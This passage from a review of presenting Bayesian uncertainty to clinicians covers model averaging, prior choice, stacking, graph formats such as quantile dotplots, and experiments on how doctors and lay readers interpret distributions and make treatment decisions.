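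These probabilities don't have to add up to 1, because several models can come within the range for the same patient. On average, 2.65 of the six did. A hospital can also check these probabilities, which is a practical advantage over posterior model probabilities. If the program gives a model a 60% chance for each of 1,000 patients, about 600 of the model's forecasts should be within the range. Several of the researchers work for InsightRX, whose software supplied the data. Hughes, Faldasz and colleagues (2026), who all also work there, take a simpler approach in *Development and Evaluation of a Vancomycin Pharmacokinetic Model Selection Algorithm*, choosing one model by age, body mass index, sex and creatinine.

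Formal Bayesian model averaging is rarer in this field. Yamaguchi, Katsube and colleagues applied it to adults in *Population pharmacokinetic modelling for vancomycin using Bayesian model averaging approach*, and *Development of averaged population pharmacokinetic model of vancomycin for paediatric patients* extends it to children. Like most research on dosing software, this work concerns drug levels rather than patients' health.

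### Who should take a statin?

Pate and colleagues show how many people the choice of model can affect. Their simplest model had the same predictors as QRISK2, the calculator that English guidance recommended for deciding who should be offered a statin. Applied to the English population of 2016, it put about 6.7 million people at or above the 10% threshold. The fullest model would have moved 3.8 million of them, or 57%, below it. The abstract describes these people as becoming eligible for statins, but according to the results they would become ineligible.

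Most of the change came from the decision whether to include calendar year in the model. Rates of heart disease and stroke were falling by about 4% a year, or a third over ten years. A patient with a 14% risk in a model that reflects conditions a decade earlier would have a risk of about 9.5% in a model that allowed for the trend. Pate and colleagues found at least as steep a decline among people already taking statins, which suggests that increased statin prescribing does not explain the fall.

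Posterior model probabilities would settle this disagreement. The estimated trend was more than ten standard errors from zero, so a model without it would have a probability near zero, although the usual ranking score hardly differed between the models. But the probabilities would also understate the remaining uncertainty. With almost 200,000 events in the data, nearly all the probability would go to one model, and that model would still omit diet and physical activity, which Pate and colleagues couldn't include because the database lacked them.

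### Three ways to show disagreement

A screen could show the patient's two risks, 4% and 20%, in several ways. The blended curve in the table is based on assumed standard deviations of 1 percentage point for model A's risk and 4 points for model B's.

| Display | What the clinician sees | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Weights beside each prediction | Model A: probability 0.8, risk 4%. Model B: probability 0.2, risk 20% | The average, unless the screen adds it |
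| One blended curve | A tall hump at 4% and a low, wide one at 20% | Which model produced which hump |
| Range of disagreement | 4% to 20% | How probable each model is |

Showing the weights lets clinicians use what they know about the models. A doctor who learns that model A's developers excluded people with diabetes can discount it for a diabetic patient. But the display then has two kinds of percentage, one for the model and one for the patient, and a hurried reader may act on the model with the larger weight. In this example, that would mean withholding a treatment worth giving at the 5% threshold. Long lists, such as 31 vancomycin models with a weight for each, are also hard to take in.

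The blended curve handles any number of models and includes the uncertainty within each one, but it has to be shown as a curve. Its average is 7.2% and its 95% interval runs from about 2% to 25%, yet there is less than a 2% probability that the risk is between 6% and 9%. Showing only the average and the interval would be the most misleading display, even though each number would be correct, because readers would naturally assume that the middle of the interval is the most probable part.

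Reporting the range requires no weights, which is an advantage when nobody trusts them. Pate and colleagues reported their results this way. But a range gives an implausible model as much influence as a good one, and adding models can widen it but never narrow it. The range can also lead to a different decision than the average. A clinician who follows the minimax-regret rule would use the midpoint, 12%, and treat the patient because it is above the 10% threshold. The average, 7.2%, is below the threshold, so a clinician using it would not treat.

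If the weights are meaningful, the best choice for two or three models seems to be to show each model's weight, its prediction and interval, and the average prediction underneath. A clinician can then see how much the models disagree and which figure to act on.

### The width of the prior

Posterior model probabilities can depend heavily on a choice that barely affects an ordinary estimate. Suppose a trial's estimate is exactly two standard errors from zero, which gives a p value of about 0.05. Model 0 is that there is no effect. Model 1 is that there is one, with a normal prior centred on zero whose standard deviation is k standard errors. If z is the number of standard errors between the estimate and zero, here 2, the Bayes factor in favour of no effect is

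√(1 + k²) × exp[−(z²/2) × k²/(1 + k²)]

The table starts the two models equal and gives effects in standard errors.

| Standard deviation of the prior (k) | Bayes factor for no effect | Probability of no effect | Estimate if there is an effect | Averaged estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 34% | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 58% | 2.0 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 13.5 | 93% | 2.0 | 0.14 |

Every row uses the same data. From the second row to the third, the estimate under model 1 stays the same, but "no effect" becomes almost certain. This happens because the wide prior spreads its probability over huge effects that the data rule out, which lowers the marginal likelihood. Bartoš and Wagenmakers note the paradox that a vague prior, usually the cautious choice for estimating an effect, strongly favours the null hypothesis in a test.

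The cetuximab trial, with a hazard ratio of 0.88 (0.77 to 1.00), is close to this case. For that trial, k = 1 means expecting hazard ratios between about 0.88 and 1.14. Setting k = 100 puts half the prior probability on drugs that multiply or divide the hazard by more than 90, which no oncologist believes, so the last row is easy to dismiss. Choosing between the other two rows is harder, and it matters because the probability of no effect crosses 50% between them.

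Narrowing the prior is not a simple solution, because a narrow prior performs badly if the effect lies elsewhere, as Bartoš and colleagues explain. They base the prior on past trials instead. When they compared 12 combinations of reasonable priors on the Cochrane data, the best had an average probability of 0.11 and the worst 0.06, a difference that few readers would notice. They also provide separate priors for 46 medical specialities, because the typical effect varies, from 0.18 standard deviations for developmental and learning problems to 0.60 for liver disease, for example.

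JASP includes these priors, and users can copy an analysis, change the prior and compare the results. Bartoš and Wagenmakers did this with nine studies of nitrogen dioxide and respiratory illness in children. A prior for lung conditions, 60% narrower than the general medical one, led to the same conclusions. The choice of prior matters more when the evidence is less clear. For an estimate two standard errors from zero, narrowing the prior by 60%, from k = 10 to k = 4, lowers the probability of no effect from 58% to 39%.

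Including a "no effect" model matters even more. With the mild sceptic's prior and no model in which the drug does exactly nothing, the blinatumomab trial gave a 95% probability of some benefit. If a "no effect" model is added with a prior probability of 0.5, and the mild sceptic's prior covers the other half, the probability of some benefit drops to 57%, and the probability of at least a 20% reduction in hazard drops from 66% to 40%. Bartoš and colleagues defend this starting point with the statistician Harold Jeffreys's argument that the simpler hypothesis stands until the data show otherwise. The opposing view, held by Gelman, is that drugs rarely do exactly nothing, so the question is how large the effect is. A display that reports either 95% or 57% should therefore state whether the analysis included a "no effect" model and, if so, its prior probability.

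### The best of a bad list

The probabilities are also relative to the models on the list, and they add up to 1 even if every model is badly wrong. Suppose a drug works in half of patients, but the list contains only two models, with response rates of 10% and 20%. After ten patients, five of whom respond, the 20% model has a probability of about 95%. After 100 patients, 50 of whom respond, its probability rises to more than 99.9999%, even though its response rate is 30 percentage points too low.

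A simple check would catch this error. If the response rate really were 20%, the chance of seeing 50 or more responses in 100 patients would be less than one in a billion. *Predictive checking* compares the observed data with what a model would be likely to produce, and it tests each model without reference to its rivals. A screen that showed a probability of 0.8 for model A could also show how A's past predictions compared with what happened to patients.

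The list of models can distort their weights even when the models are good. If a third model, almost a copy of A, is added to the heart attack example and all three have equal starting probabilities, the two versions of A end up with a combined probability of 0.89. The average risk falls from 7.2% to 5.8% without any new evidence. Researchers tend to build on one another's models, so published lists probably contain many near-copies.

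### Stacking

*Stacking* looks for the combination of models that predicts best, without trying to identify the true one. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, recommend it when the true model is not among the candidates, where they consider ordinary model averaging flawed. *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking* (2024) adopts it for a similar reason and adds predictive checks.

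The method leaves out one patient at a time, fits each model to the others, and records the probability that the model gives to the left-out patient's actual outcome. It then finds the weights that maximise

Σᵢ log[w₁ × p(yᵢ | the other patients, model 1) + w₂ × p(yᵢ | the other patients, model 2) + …]

where yᵢ is patient i's outcome and the weights are at least 0 and add up to 1. Each patient therefore acts as a small test of how well the blend predicts someone it has not seen.

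Suppose a hospital compares two calculators without refitting them, using equal numbers of younger and older patients. Calculator A gives a typical probability of 0.90 to what happened to the younger patients but only 0.50 for the older ones. Calculator B gives 0.50 for the younger patients and 0.88 for the older. The hospital could weight the calculators in either of two ways.

| Number of patients | Posterior probability of A | Stacking weight of A |
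|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 0.99999 | 0.53 |

With enough patients, even A's slight overall advantage gives it nearly all the posterior probability. Stacking keeps both calculators because each predicts better where the other is weak. The blend gives a typical probability of 0.70 to the actual outcomes, compared with 0.67 for A alone. Stacking also solves the problem of near-copies, since adding a duplicate of A doesn't change the best blend.

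For an individual older patient, though, the blend gives a typical probability of 0.68 to the patient's outcome, whereas B alone would give 0.88. A hospital that noticed this pattern would use A for younger patients and B for older ones, much as van Os and colleagues let the weights depend on each patient's characteristics.

Stacking can't correct an error that all the models make in the same direction. If every model predicts a risk below 5% and the true risk is 12%, no weighted average of them reaches 12%. Yoo (2018), in *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions*, makes the more general point, which Yao and colleagues acknowledge, that a weighted sum cannot reproduce data that arose in some other way. For example, if two causes of illness add to each other in the same patient, averaging a model of each cause will miss their combined effect.

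Reliable weights also require outcomes from many patients similar to the next one. With few patients, the weights are unstable, so Yao and colleagues add a step to stabilize them. *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction* (2023) reports that stacking can be more robust than Bayesian model averaging, possibly because stacking tests models on data they have not seen. This testing offers less protection if the hospital's patients change or the weights come from another hospital.

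A stacking weight is also not the probability that a model is true, and a screen shouldn't present it as one. Bartoš and colleagues object that methods based on out-of-sample prediction can't give strong support to a simple model. If a drug does nothing, a model that allows for an effect will soon estimate that effect as almost zero and predict nearly as well as the model with no effect. The more flexible model may keep some weight however many patients join the trial, whereas its posterior probability would gradually fall towards zero. Stacking therefore suits a calculator that predicts what will happen to a patient, but it is a poor way to tell a clinician whether a drug works.

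## Which pictures of a distribution are read correctly?

Software can calculate a distribution correctly and still draw it in a way that readers misread. Most experiments on this problem recruited lay volunteers online and gave them non-medical tasks, such as catching a bus or winning a game. A few tested researchers or health professionals, but seldom on treatment decisions.

### One posterior, drawn twice

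In the trial where six of ten patients responded, the posterior for the response rate was Beta(9,11). Drawn as a *density curve*, it is a single hump that rises from about 15%, peaks at 44% and returns to the axis at about 75%. To find the probability that the drug works in more than 40% of patients, a clinician has to judge by eye that two-thirds of the area under the curve lies to the right of 40%.

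A *quantile dotplot* shows the same distribution as a fixed number of dots, each with an equal share of the probability. With 20 dots, each is worth 5%. The program puts them at evenly spaced percentiles (the 2.5th, the 7.5th and so on up to the 97.5th) and stacks the ones that are close together. Turned on its side, the plot for Beta(9,11) looks like this:

| Response rate | Dots |
|---|---|
| 20–25% | ● |
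| 25–30% | ● |
| 30–35% | ●● |
| 35–40% | ●●● |
| 40–45% | ●●● |
| 45–50% | ●●●● |
| 50–55% | ●● |
| 55–60% | ●● |
| 60–65% | ● |
| 65–70% | ● |

Thirteen of the 20 dots are above 40%, so the reader estimates a 65% probability that the drug works in more than 40% of patients. The exact figure is 67%. But the dots leave out rare possibilities, such as the 1% probability that the drug works in more than 70% of patients. That is harmless here, but it would matter if the plot showed the risk of a fatal side effect.

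### What each form asks of the reader

| Form | How to find the probability that the rate exceeds 40% | Likely misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bar | See that 40% lies between 24% and 67%, then guess | All values inside are equally probable, and values outside are impossible |
| Density curve | Judge the share of the area to the right of 40% | The height at 40% is its probability |
| Gradient or shaded band | Judge how much of the shading lies beyond 40% | The edge of the shading is a firm limit |
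| Cumulative curve | Read the height of the line at 40% | The highest point is the most probable value |
| Quantile dotplot | Count the dots above 40% | Each dot is a patient |
| Animated draws | Count the frames that show a rate above 40% | The first few frames are typical |

*Cumulative curves* usually plot the probability of a value up to each point on the axis. The version in the table plots the probability of a larger value, like the line drawn earlier for the OPTIMISE trial. Clinicians can read that probability directly from the curve, but the average is harder to find.

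An interval bar is the least useful picture for reading off a probability. *Decoupling Judgment and Decision Making* (2023) points out that dot counts and areas represent probability directly, while the width of an interval does not. A reader who assumes the probability is spread evenly over the interval would put the chance of a response rate above 60% at about 15%, when it is 9%.

### Bars and intervals

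Bar charts that show an average with an error bar lead readers to judge a value just below the top of the bar more probable than one the same distance above it, although the two are equally probable if the distribution is symmetrical. Newman and Scholl (2012) called this the *within-the-bar bias*. Correll and Gleicher (2014) explored other ways to draw an average and its error.

Error bars are hard to read even without the bar underneath, because they can show different quantities. *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects* (Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, 2020) cites a review of articles published in *Nature Methods* in 2012. In 49% of cases the error bars showed the standard error, which describes the precision of the average, and in 42% they showed the standard deviation, which describes the spread of individual results. In another 5% they were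 not explained.

Researchers also make these mistakes. *Revealing undergraduate biology students' conception of variability and error bars within graphing* cites a survey in which 31.5% of published authors misjudged from error bars whether a difference was statistically significant. Hofman and colleagues cite a different study in which researchers and graduate students agreed, on average, with more than half of the false statements they read about confidence intervals.

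Intervals also hide the shape of a distribution. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* makes the same objection to bar charts. For the patient with two possible vancomycin clearances, an interval would draw the eye to the middle of the range, even though the true clearance is almost certainly not there.

### Shaded bands

A gradient uses darker colour for more probable values, and a fan or band shades the area around a forecast line. If the edge of a band marks the 95th percentile and just touches a threshold, the chance of exceeding the threshold is 5%. If the threshold falls anywhere else, the reader has to estimate the chance. *Visualizing Uncertainty to Promote Clinicians’ Understanding of Measurement Error* describes an experiment in which teachers mostly found blur and colour shading confusing. The shading either made no difference to their decisions or led them to misjudge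 the uncertainty in test scores.

Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, tested shaded bands with 16 staff at a hospital, 12 of whom were ward managers or their assistants. A program predicted how many nurses a ward would need and how many would be absent on each shift, with a 95% band around each prediction. The researchers scored the answers from 0 to 1, deducting marks for missing a day and for naming a wrong one.

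Participants did well at finding the days that needed action, scoring 0.94 with the band and 0.96 without it. They scored only 0.31 and 0.38 when asked which days had the least and most certain forecasts. The answer depended only on the width of the band, and participants could press a button on the screen to read that a wider band meant a less certain forecast. Their average confidence in their decisions was 3.9 out of 7 with the band and 5.0 without it.

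A third version also showed how the previous month's forecasts had turned out. Average confidence was 4.4, which could have been chance in so small a group. The researchers also drew the bands by hand to suit the questions. But width is the simplest thing a band shows, so it is a bad sign that experienced planners misread it.

In *Clinician-in-the-Loop Smart Home System to Detect Urinary Tract Infection Flare-Ups* (2025), 42 nurses rated plots of a person's risk of infection and considered those with calibrated intervals the most reliable and the most useful for action. All six questions asked for opinions, so the ratings don't show whether the nurses read the intervals correctly.

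### Counting dots and catching buses

The quantile dotplot comes from research on bus apps. In a 2016 online experiment, 541 volunteers, most of them users of one such app, looked at forecasts of arrival times and estimated probabilities, such as the chance that a bus would come within ten minutes. When the true answer was 50%, their estimates typically varied by about 11 percentage points with a 20-dot plot and 13 with a density curve. With 100 dots the advantage disappeared, probably because people stopped counting. The volunteers also found the density curve better-looking.

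*Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (Fernandes, Walls and colleagues, 2018) tested whether better reading leads to better decisions. The study assigned a display to each of 408 paid online workers recruited through Mechanical Turk. In each of 40 rounds, participants saw a forecast, chose when to arrive at the bus stop, and learned what happened. One scenario paid 8 coins per minute of television at home and 14 per minute at brunch with friends, and deducted 14 per minute of waiting at the stop. Participants received real money for their coins.

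By the last round, people using 50 dots earned an average of 97% of the best possible payoff, 5 percentage points more than with a single predicted time (95% interval 2 to 8). Their choices were also more consistent. Cumulative curves did almost as well, although earlier research had suggested that the public finds them confusing. Density curves and interval bars did worse.

A sentence giving the time after which the bus had an 85% chance of arriving was little better than showing no uncertainty, but sentences using 60% or 99% came close to the best pictures. A designer who knows which probability matters for a decision could therefore use a single sentence. However, clinical software usually serves patients with different thresholds, which favours a display that works for any of them.

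The gain was modest, since participants shown a single predicted time already earned about 92% of the best payoff. Participants also learned from 40 rounds of immediate feedback, whereas a clinician may wait months for an outcome and never finds out what the other treatment would have done.

*The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (2023) re-examined the bus experiment and found that the average arrival time was, in principle, enough. Each forecast had a different average, so a perfectly rational reader who knew the full set could have inferred the rest of the forecast from it. The pictures therefore helped people reason, and software can sometimes do that reasoning for them. A bus app could recommend when to leave, as STAR recommends an insulin dose.

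The bus task is more like choosing a dose than deciding on a biopsy, because arriving either too early or too late has drawbacks. A better picture would probably help less with a yes-or-no treatment decision, where the mean risk is usually enough.

The dots were also simpler to interpret in the bus task, where each was a possible arrival time for one bus. In a posterior for a response rate, each dot is a possible average across all patients. A clinician used to pictures of "100 people like you" could easily think that 13 dots above 40% mean that 13 of 20 patients will respond, when the best prediction is 9. *MetaExplorer* (2023) shows the results of combined studies as dotplots instead of confidence intervals, so its users also have to read each dot as a possible average.

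Other experiments add some practical advice:

- **Explain the dots.** In a first pilot for *From Delays to Densities* (2024), people who had never seen a quantile dotplot thought it fuzzier than a density curve. In a second pilot with an explanation, people ranked it as the more concrete of the two.
- **Be careful about marking the average.** Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020), in *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*, tested intervals, density curves, 20-dot plots and animated draws with Mechanical Turk workers, each with and without a line at the average. The line slightly biased both their estimates of an effect's size and their decisions.
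- **Test the decision itself.** *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020), a review, notes that the best picture for judging the size of an effect may not be the best for making a decision.

### Animated draws

*Hypothetical outcome plots* show a distribution as a series of frames, each containing one random draw. The viewer estimates the probability of passing a threshold by judging how often the draws pass it. Hofman and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Hullman and others in which people judged how often one quantity would exceed another more accurately with these plots than with error bars or violin plots, which show density as width.

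The probability a viewer reads from an animation depends on how long they watch. Hofman and colleagues ran theirs at 2.5 frames a second, so a viewer sees 50 frames in 20 seconds. If the true probability is 67%, the share of those frames showing the outcome would typically be off by about 7 percentage points by chance, even if the viewer counted perfectly. A still dotplot shows the same share every time.

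Animation is more useful when two quantities matter at once. In the blog post *Subtleties of discretized density plots*, Hullman explains that animated draws can show joint probabilities that would otherwise need many still pictures or an extra visual code such as colour. With the ELAN trial, for example, each frame could show a plausible pair of effects, one on strokes and one on brain haemorrhages. A clinician would see that about four frames in five met both conditions that Efthimiou and colleagues set.

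### A precise average and an unpredictable patient

Any of the forms above can also show the wrong distribution for the reader's question. Hofman and colleagues tested this with about 2,400 Mechanical Turk workers, who played an imaginary game of sliding boulders across ice against an equally skilled rival. The longer slide won 250 "Ice Dollars". Players could rent a special boulder that slid 104 metres on average, compared with 100 for the standard one. The standard deviation was about 15 metres, so the special boulder would win only 57% of the time. Renting it was therefore worth 17.5 Ice Dollars, which is 250 times the 7-percentage-point gain over an even chance.

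Half the players saw 95% confidence intervals for the two boulders' average slide distances. Each interval was based on 1,000 slides, so it was only about 2 metres wide, and there was a clear gap between the two. The other half saw the ranges that held 95% of individual slides, which were about 60 metres wide and overlapped almost completely. On average, players who saw the narrow intervals put their chance of winning at 86% and offered 80 Ice Dollars, while those who saw the wide ranges said 67% and offered 50.

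Giving both kinds of interval in the caption helped only a little, with offers of 72 and 54 Ice Dollars. This is a reason to doubt the advice to add "on average" to statements about a trial's result, because readers may rely more on the picture than on the words.

A second experiment with new volunteers compared four graphs of the same boulders:

| What the graph showed | Average offer (Ice Dollars) |
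|---|---|
| Intervals for the averages | 88 |
| Intervals for the averages, on an axis long enough for individual slides | 70 |
| Ranges for individual slides | 52 |
| Animated individual slides | 49 |

Even the best two groups offered almost three times the fair price. When the special boulder had a larger advantage, with a 76% chance of winning, these two groups offered close to the fair price of 65.

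The researchers also asked the players to place 100 balls on a scale to show where they expected 100 slides to end. All groups got the averages about right. But players who had seen intervals for the averages put the balls too close together, which suggests that they mistook the precision of the average for the predictability of a single slide.

These were lay volunteers. The researchers excluded about a quarter of those in the first experiment for failing a check question about an even contest, though including them gave similar results. Zhang and colleagues found the same error among medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty. Experts who saw only the precision of the average significantly overestimated treatment effects. Those who also saw the spread of outcomes judged more accurately, and their other impressions of the findings were unchanged on average.

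Readers also struggle to convert one kind of interval into the other. A player would have had to multiply the intervals in the first graph by about 32, the square root of 1,000, to recover the spread of slides. *Having Confidence in My Confidence Intervals* (2025) asked people who worked with Wikipedia page-view figures, which had random noise added for privacy, how the interval for a ten-day average compares with the interval for one day. The ten-day interval is about a third as wide, but only three participants knew this, and several thought it would be wider.

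The same thing can happen with a drug. Suppose 1,000 treated patients have an average blood pressure of 136 mmHg and 1,000 untreated patients have an average of 140, with the same spread as the boulders. The posteriors for the two averages would be narrow and well apart, and the drug would look certain to help. Yet a randomly chosen treated patient would have lower blood pressure than a randomly chosen untreated one only 57% of the time. A larger trial would make the posteriors narrower without changing the 57%.

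The 57% is not the probability that the drug helps a patient, though. Like the boulder game, it compares two different people, whereas a patient needs to know how they would do with and without the drug. The drug might lower everyone's blood pressure by exactly 4 mmHg, which would make it completely reliable even though patients' pressures differ. A graph of outcomes could therefore make a reliable drug look unreliable.

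Two worked examples show how far the average and the individual effect can differ. In a simulated trial of 50,000 people in *Individual Treatment Effect* (2025), a treatment cures 3% of people, harms 1% and does nothing for the rest. The average benefit is 2.0 percentage points (1.7 to 2.2), but the 95% prediction interval for one person's effect contains only zero. *A Pragmatic Framework for Bayesian Utility Magnitude-Based Decisions* (2025) gives a hypothetical example in which the average benefit is 0.25, known to within 0.01, and the standard deviation of individual effects is 0.50, so about 31% of people would be worse off with the treatment.

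That framework recommends reporting a prediction interval for the effect on a randomly selected person. The data for this are hard to get because most trials, like OPTIMISE, give each person only one of the treatments. Konigorski, Ried‐Larsen and Schmid (2026), in *Digital N‐of‐1 trials and their application in experimental physiology*, explain that giving each person both treatments once still isn't enough to measure individual effects, and that people who seem to respond the first time often don't the second time. An *N-of-1 trial* switches one patient back and forth between treatments several times, which can reveal how the treatments affect that patient. It works best for chronic conditions and treatments that start and stop acting quickly.

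For most drugs, software can show how certain the average effect is and how widely outcomes vary on each treatment, but not how widely the effect varies from patient to patient. *Meaningful Associations Redux* shows one way to display the first two together, using data on prenatal drug exposure and children's brain scans. One panel plots every child as a dot, and a magnified panel shows the small difference between the averages with its uncertainty. The magnified panel needs its own clearly labelled axis, or it could create the same illusion as the narrow intervals in the boulder game.

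Dots can show both kinds of uncertainty too, if the two plots look different. For the ten-patient trial, one plot would have the 20 dots above, spread from 24% to 67%, and the other would have 20 human figures, nine of them coloured as responders. If 4,500 of 10,000 patients had responded, all the dots would be between 44% and 46%, but nine figures would still be coloured.

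## What do clinicians do when they are shown distributions?

Most of the graph experiments measured whether people read a graph correctly, but a clinician can do that and still prescribe from habit. Few studies have examined health professionals' treatment decisions. The most direct is Lehmann's 2007 trial of Bayesian communication, the web software that combines a reader's own prior with a trial's data.

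### Forty-nine clinicians and a Bayesian web page

Lehmann randomly assigned 49 clinicians to read a report of a trial of either moxifloxacin, an antibiotic, for pneumonia or omalizumab, an antibody, for asthma, with a sample size of either 50 or 250. They all used a page with conventional statistics first, then a Bayesian page. The Bayesian page asked for the smallest important difference and for their prior beliefs about the control group's results and the difference the drug would make. Clinicians rated how far they would consider using the drug before and after seeing the evidence.

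Lehmann listed four things that a Bayesian clinician should do and checked each one.

| What a Bayesian clinician should do | What the 49 clinicians did |
|---|---|
| Hold different priors for different diseases | Average priors were 70 for moxifloxacin and 18 for omalizumab, but priors about the difference each drug would make were similar |
| Be more willing to use a drug they expect to help more | Willingness beforehand did not correlate with the prior for the difference |
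| Be more willing after the trial if the posterior probability is higher | No correlation overall, but willingness rose in all nine cases where the probability exceeded 0.95 |
| Pay more attention to a larger trial | The Bayesian page had no significant effect on this |

The nine cases are encouraging but hard to interpret. If willingness were equally likely to rise or fall, nine rises out of nine would happen by chance about once in 500 tries. But a favourable trial probably makes most readers more willing in any format. If 80% of the clinicians would have become more willing anyway, nine out of nine would happen 13% of the time. Everyone also saw the conventional page first, so it may have caused some of the rises.

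The result for sample size is more discouraging, because a posterior ought to help clinicians take sample size into account. Suppose a drug raises the cure rate in a trial from 70% to 80%. With a flat prior, the probability that the true gain is at least five percentage points is about 72% with 50 patients per group and about 90% with 250, so a clinician who followed the posterior would be noticeably keener on the drug after the larger trial. The Bayesian page didn't make Lehmann's clinicians more responsive to sample size, although with only about 12 people in each combination of drug and sample size, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

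The small sample also weakens the other negative findings. With 49 people, a true correlation of 0.3 would fail to reach significance about 45% of the time. Clinicians with the same posterior can also reasonably disagree about a drug, since one may worry more about cost or side effects. A stricter test would compare each clinician's change in willingness with the change in that clinician's own probabilities.

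Before the trial, clinicians who expected a larger benefit from the drug were not measurably keener to use it. Either the numbers they typed in did not capture what they believed, or their willingness depended mostly on other things, such as guidelines or familiarity. In both cases, a posterior calculated from those numbers would poorly predict what they will do. Lehmann concluded that clinicians would need a better explanation of the concepts and of what the calculations imply before they adopted the method.

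### Preferring Bayesian results and understanding them

Clinicians have a poor grasp of conventional statistical results. In *Performance of Orthopaedic Shoulder and Elbow Surgeons on a Biostatistical Knowledge Examination*, 9.1% of surgeons correctly interpreted a 95% confidence interval and its statistical significance, compared with 11.9% of internal medicine residents in an earlier survey by Windish and colleagues. Some of these errors may be due to confusingly worded questions.

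Advocates of Bayesian methods often argue that Bayesian results are easier to understand than conventional ones. A working group of the Drug Information Association, which promotes wider use of Bayesian methods in drug development, tested this in *Why are There not More Bayesian Clinical Trials?* (2023). The group surveyed more than 300 researchers and clinicians, according to a summary on the website of Cytel, which had an employee on the team (Struntz, 2023). Most of the clinicians who answered additional questions misunderstood or were unsure about both the conventional and the Bayesian results. After reading accurate interpretations of both, clinicians generally judged the Bayesian results more useful.

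Efthimiou and colleagues cite this survey in support of giving clinicians statements such as "there is a 90% probability that the new treatment is effective". The survey supports the claim that clinicians like such statements once someone has explained them, but most respondents struggled to understand a posterior without help. The clinicians who chose to answer the extra questions may also have been unusually interested in statistics, so the typical clinician might do worse. Software should therefore put the interpretation into words next to the curve.

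### Formats that changed what people chose

Three trials compared ways of presenting medical evidence to people who then had to make a decision. They show how much the format can change that decision, though none compared a full posterior with a point estimate.

#### A positive test

*Presentation of Diagnostic Information to Doctors May Change Their Interpretation* (Ben-Shlomo, Collin and colleagues, 2015) reports a study that gave 874 doctors, most of them in the United Kingdom, an invented case. Debbie, 35, has a 50% chance of having "Green syndrome", a disease that can leave people in a wheelchair. A blood test detects 60% of people with the disease and is negative in 90% of people without it. Debbie tests positive, and the doctor can treat her, leave her untreated or order a brain biopsy, which is much more accurate than the blood test but occasionally fatal.

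The correct probability that Debbie has the disease is 86%. Of 1,000 patients like her, 300 of the 500 with the disease test positive, as do 50 of the 500 without it, so 300 of the 350 who test positive have the disease. All the doctors received a short text about the test's accuracy, and some were randomly assigned to receive a diagram as well. One group had a *nomogram*, on which the reader draws a line through the starting probability and the test's likelihood ratio to find the new probability. Another had a *probability-modifying plot*, a curve that gives the new probability for every starting probability. The third had a *natural frequency tree*, which shows the 1,000 patients divided into groups.

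| What doctors received | Gave the correct probability | Would treat | Would order a biopsy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 11.8% | 55.7% | 31.0% |
| Text and nomogram | 25.8% | 57.7% | 28.9% |
| Text and probability-modifying plot | 39.9% | 65.1% | 26.2% |
| Text and natural frequency tree | 35.3% | 64.3% | 26.6% |

The diagrams seem to have affected treatment by improving doctors' estimates of the probability. When Ben-Shlomo and colleagues adjusted for the probability each doctor gave, the plot's effect on treatment disappeared and the tree's effect shrank. Doctors also acted fairly sensibly on their estimates. Those who would treat Debbie had put the probability at 81% on average, those who wanted a biopsy at 71%, and those who would do neither at 54%. Decision theory predicts this pattern, because a further test is most useful when the probability is neither high enough to justify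 treatment nor low enough to rule it out.

The case has no right answer. The drug costs £30,000 and makes 30% of patients lose hair, so a doctor who knew the probability was 86% could still reasonably order a biopsy. The trial shows that the format changed decisions, but not that it improved them. The evidence for the change in treatment is also modest, since the confidence interval for the tree just includes no effect and the one for the plot just excludes it.

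Even with the best diagram, more than 60% of doctors gave the wrong probability of disease after a positive test. In the tree group, 84% correctly reported that 300 patients with the disease had a positive test, but only 35% gave the right probability, which required dividing 300 by the 350 total positive tests. Software could do this division, but a doctor unsure of the starting probability would still benefit from the plot, which shows that the probability after a positive test is 72% if the starting probability is 30%, and 93% if it is 70%.

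Education may not reach the doctors who need it most. About 36% of participants took an optional tutorial on diagnostic tests, and those who had already scored well on the knowledge questions were more likely to take it.

#### Ten trials in ten minutes

Bian, Weir and colleagues (2018), in *Interactive Visual Displays for Interpreting the Results of Clinical Trials*, asked 20 physicians to plan treatment for two difficult cases, one of rheumatoid arthritis and one of diabetes. The physicians used ten PubMed abstracts for one case and, for the other, a program that showed the results of ten trials in tables and graphs, with up to four trials side by side. Each session lasted ten minutes, to imitate the time pressure of a patient visit.

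The physicians strongly preferred the program. They rated it better for speed, effectiveness, effort and enjoyment, and they completed simple tasks with it in 3 to 11 seconds. Bian and colleagues also asked for a treatment decision in each case, but they mainly compared the physicians' ratings, and each case had several reasonable treatments. They left the question of whether clinicians would choose better treatments with the program to future studies.

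#### Five drugs and a set of preferences

A much larger trial shows that ratings alone can be a poor guide. In *Communication of information on benefits and harms of multiple competing medical interventions*, Ostinelli, Efthimiou and colleagues (2026) asked members of the public to choose among five fictional drugs for social anxiety. The evidence covered two benefits, two side effects and how many people stopped treatment. Participants also received a patient's preferences about these outcomes, which made one drug the right choice.

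The trial compared the summary table used in Cochrane reviews, which is mostly text, with two other formats. A *Kilim plot* puts all the drugs and outcomes in a single table with graphical elements, and a *Vitruvian plot* gives each drug its own coloured chart. All three formats also give some indication of how certain the evidence is.

| | Cochrane table | Kilim plot | Vitruvian plot |
|---|---|---|---|
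| Chose the right drug | 26% | 39% | 53% |
| Chose the drug with missing evidence | 21% | 18% | 4% |
| Answered "I don't know" | 8% | 1% | 3% |
| Difficulty in deciding (0 is best, 100 worst) | 32.1 | 21.9 | 20.9 |
| Belief in own ability to decide (higher is better) | 66.4 | 75.0 | 74.1 |

Someone picking one of the five drugs at random would be right 20% of the time, so people with the Cochrane table did little better than guessing. People with either plot did clearly better. The two plots raised confidence by about the same amount, but people chose the right drug much more often with the Vitruvian plot than with the Kilim plot. Confidence ratings alone would not have shown this difference. With the Kilim plot, 61% of people failed to choose the right drug, but only 1% said they didn't know.

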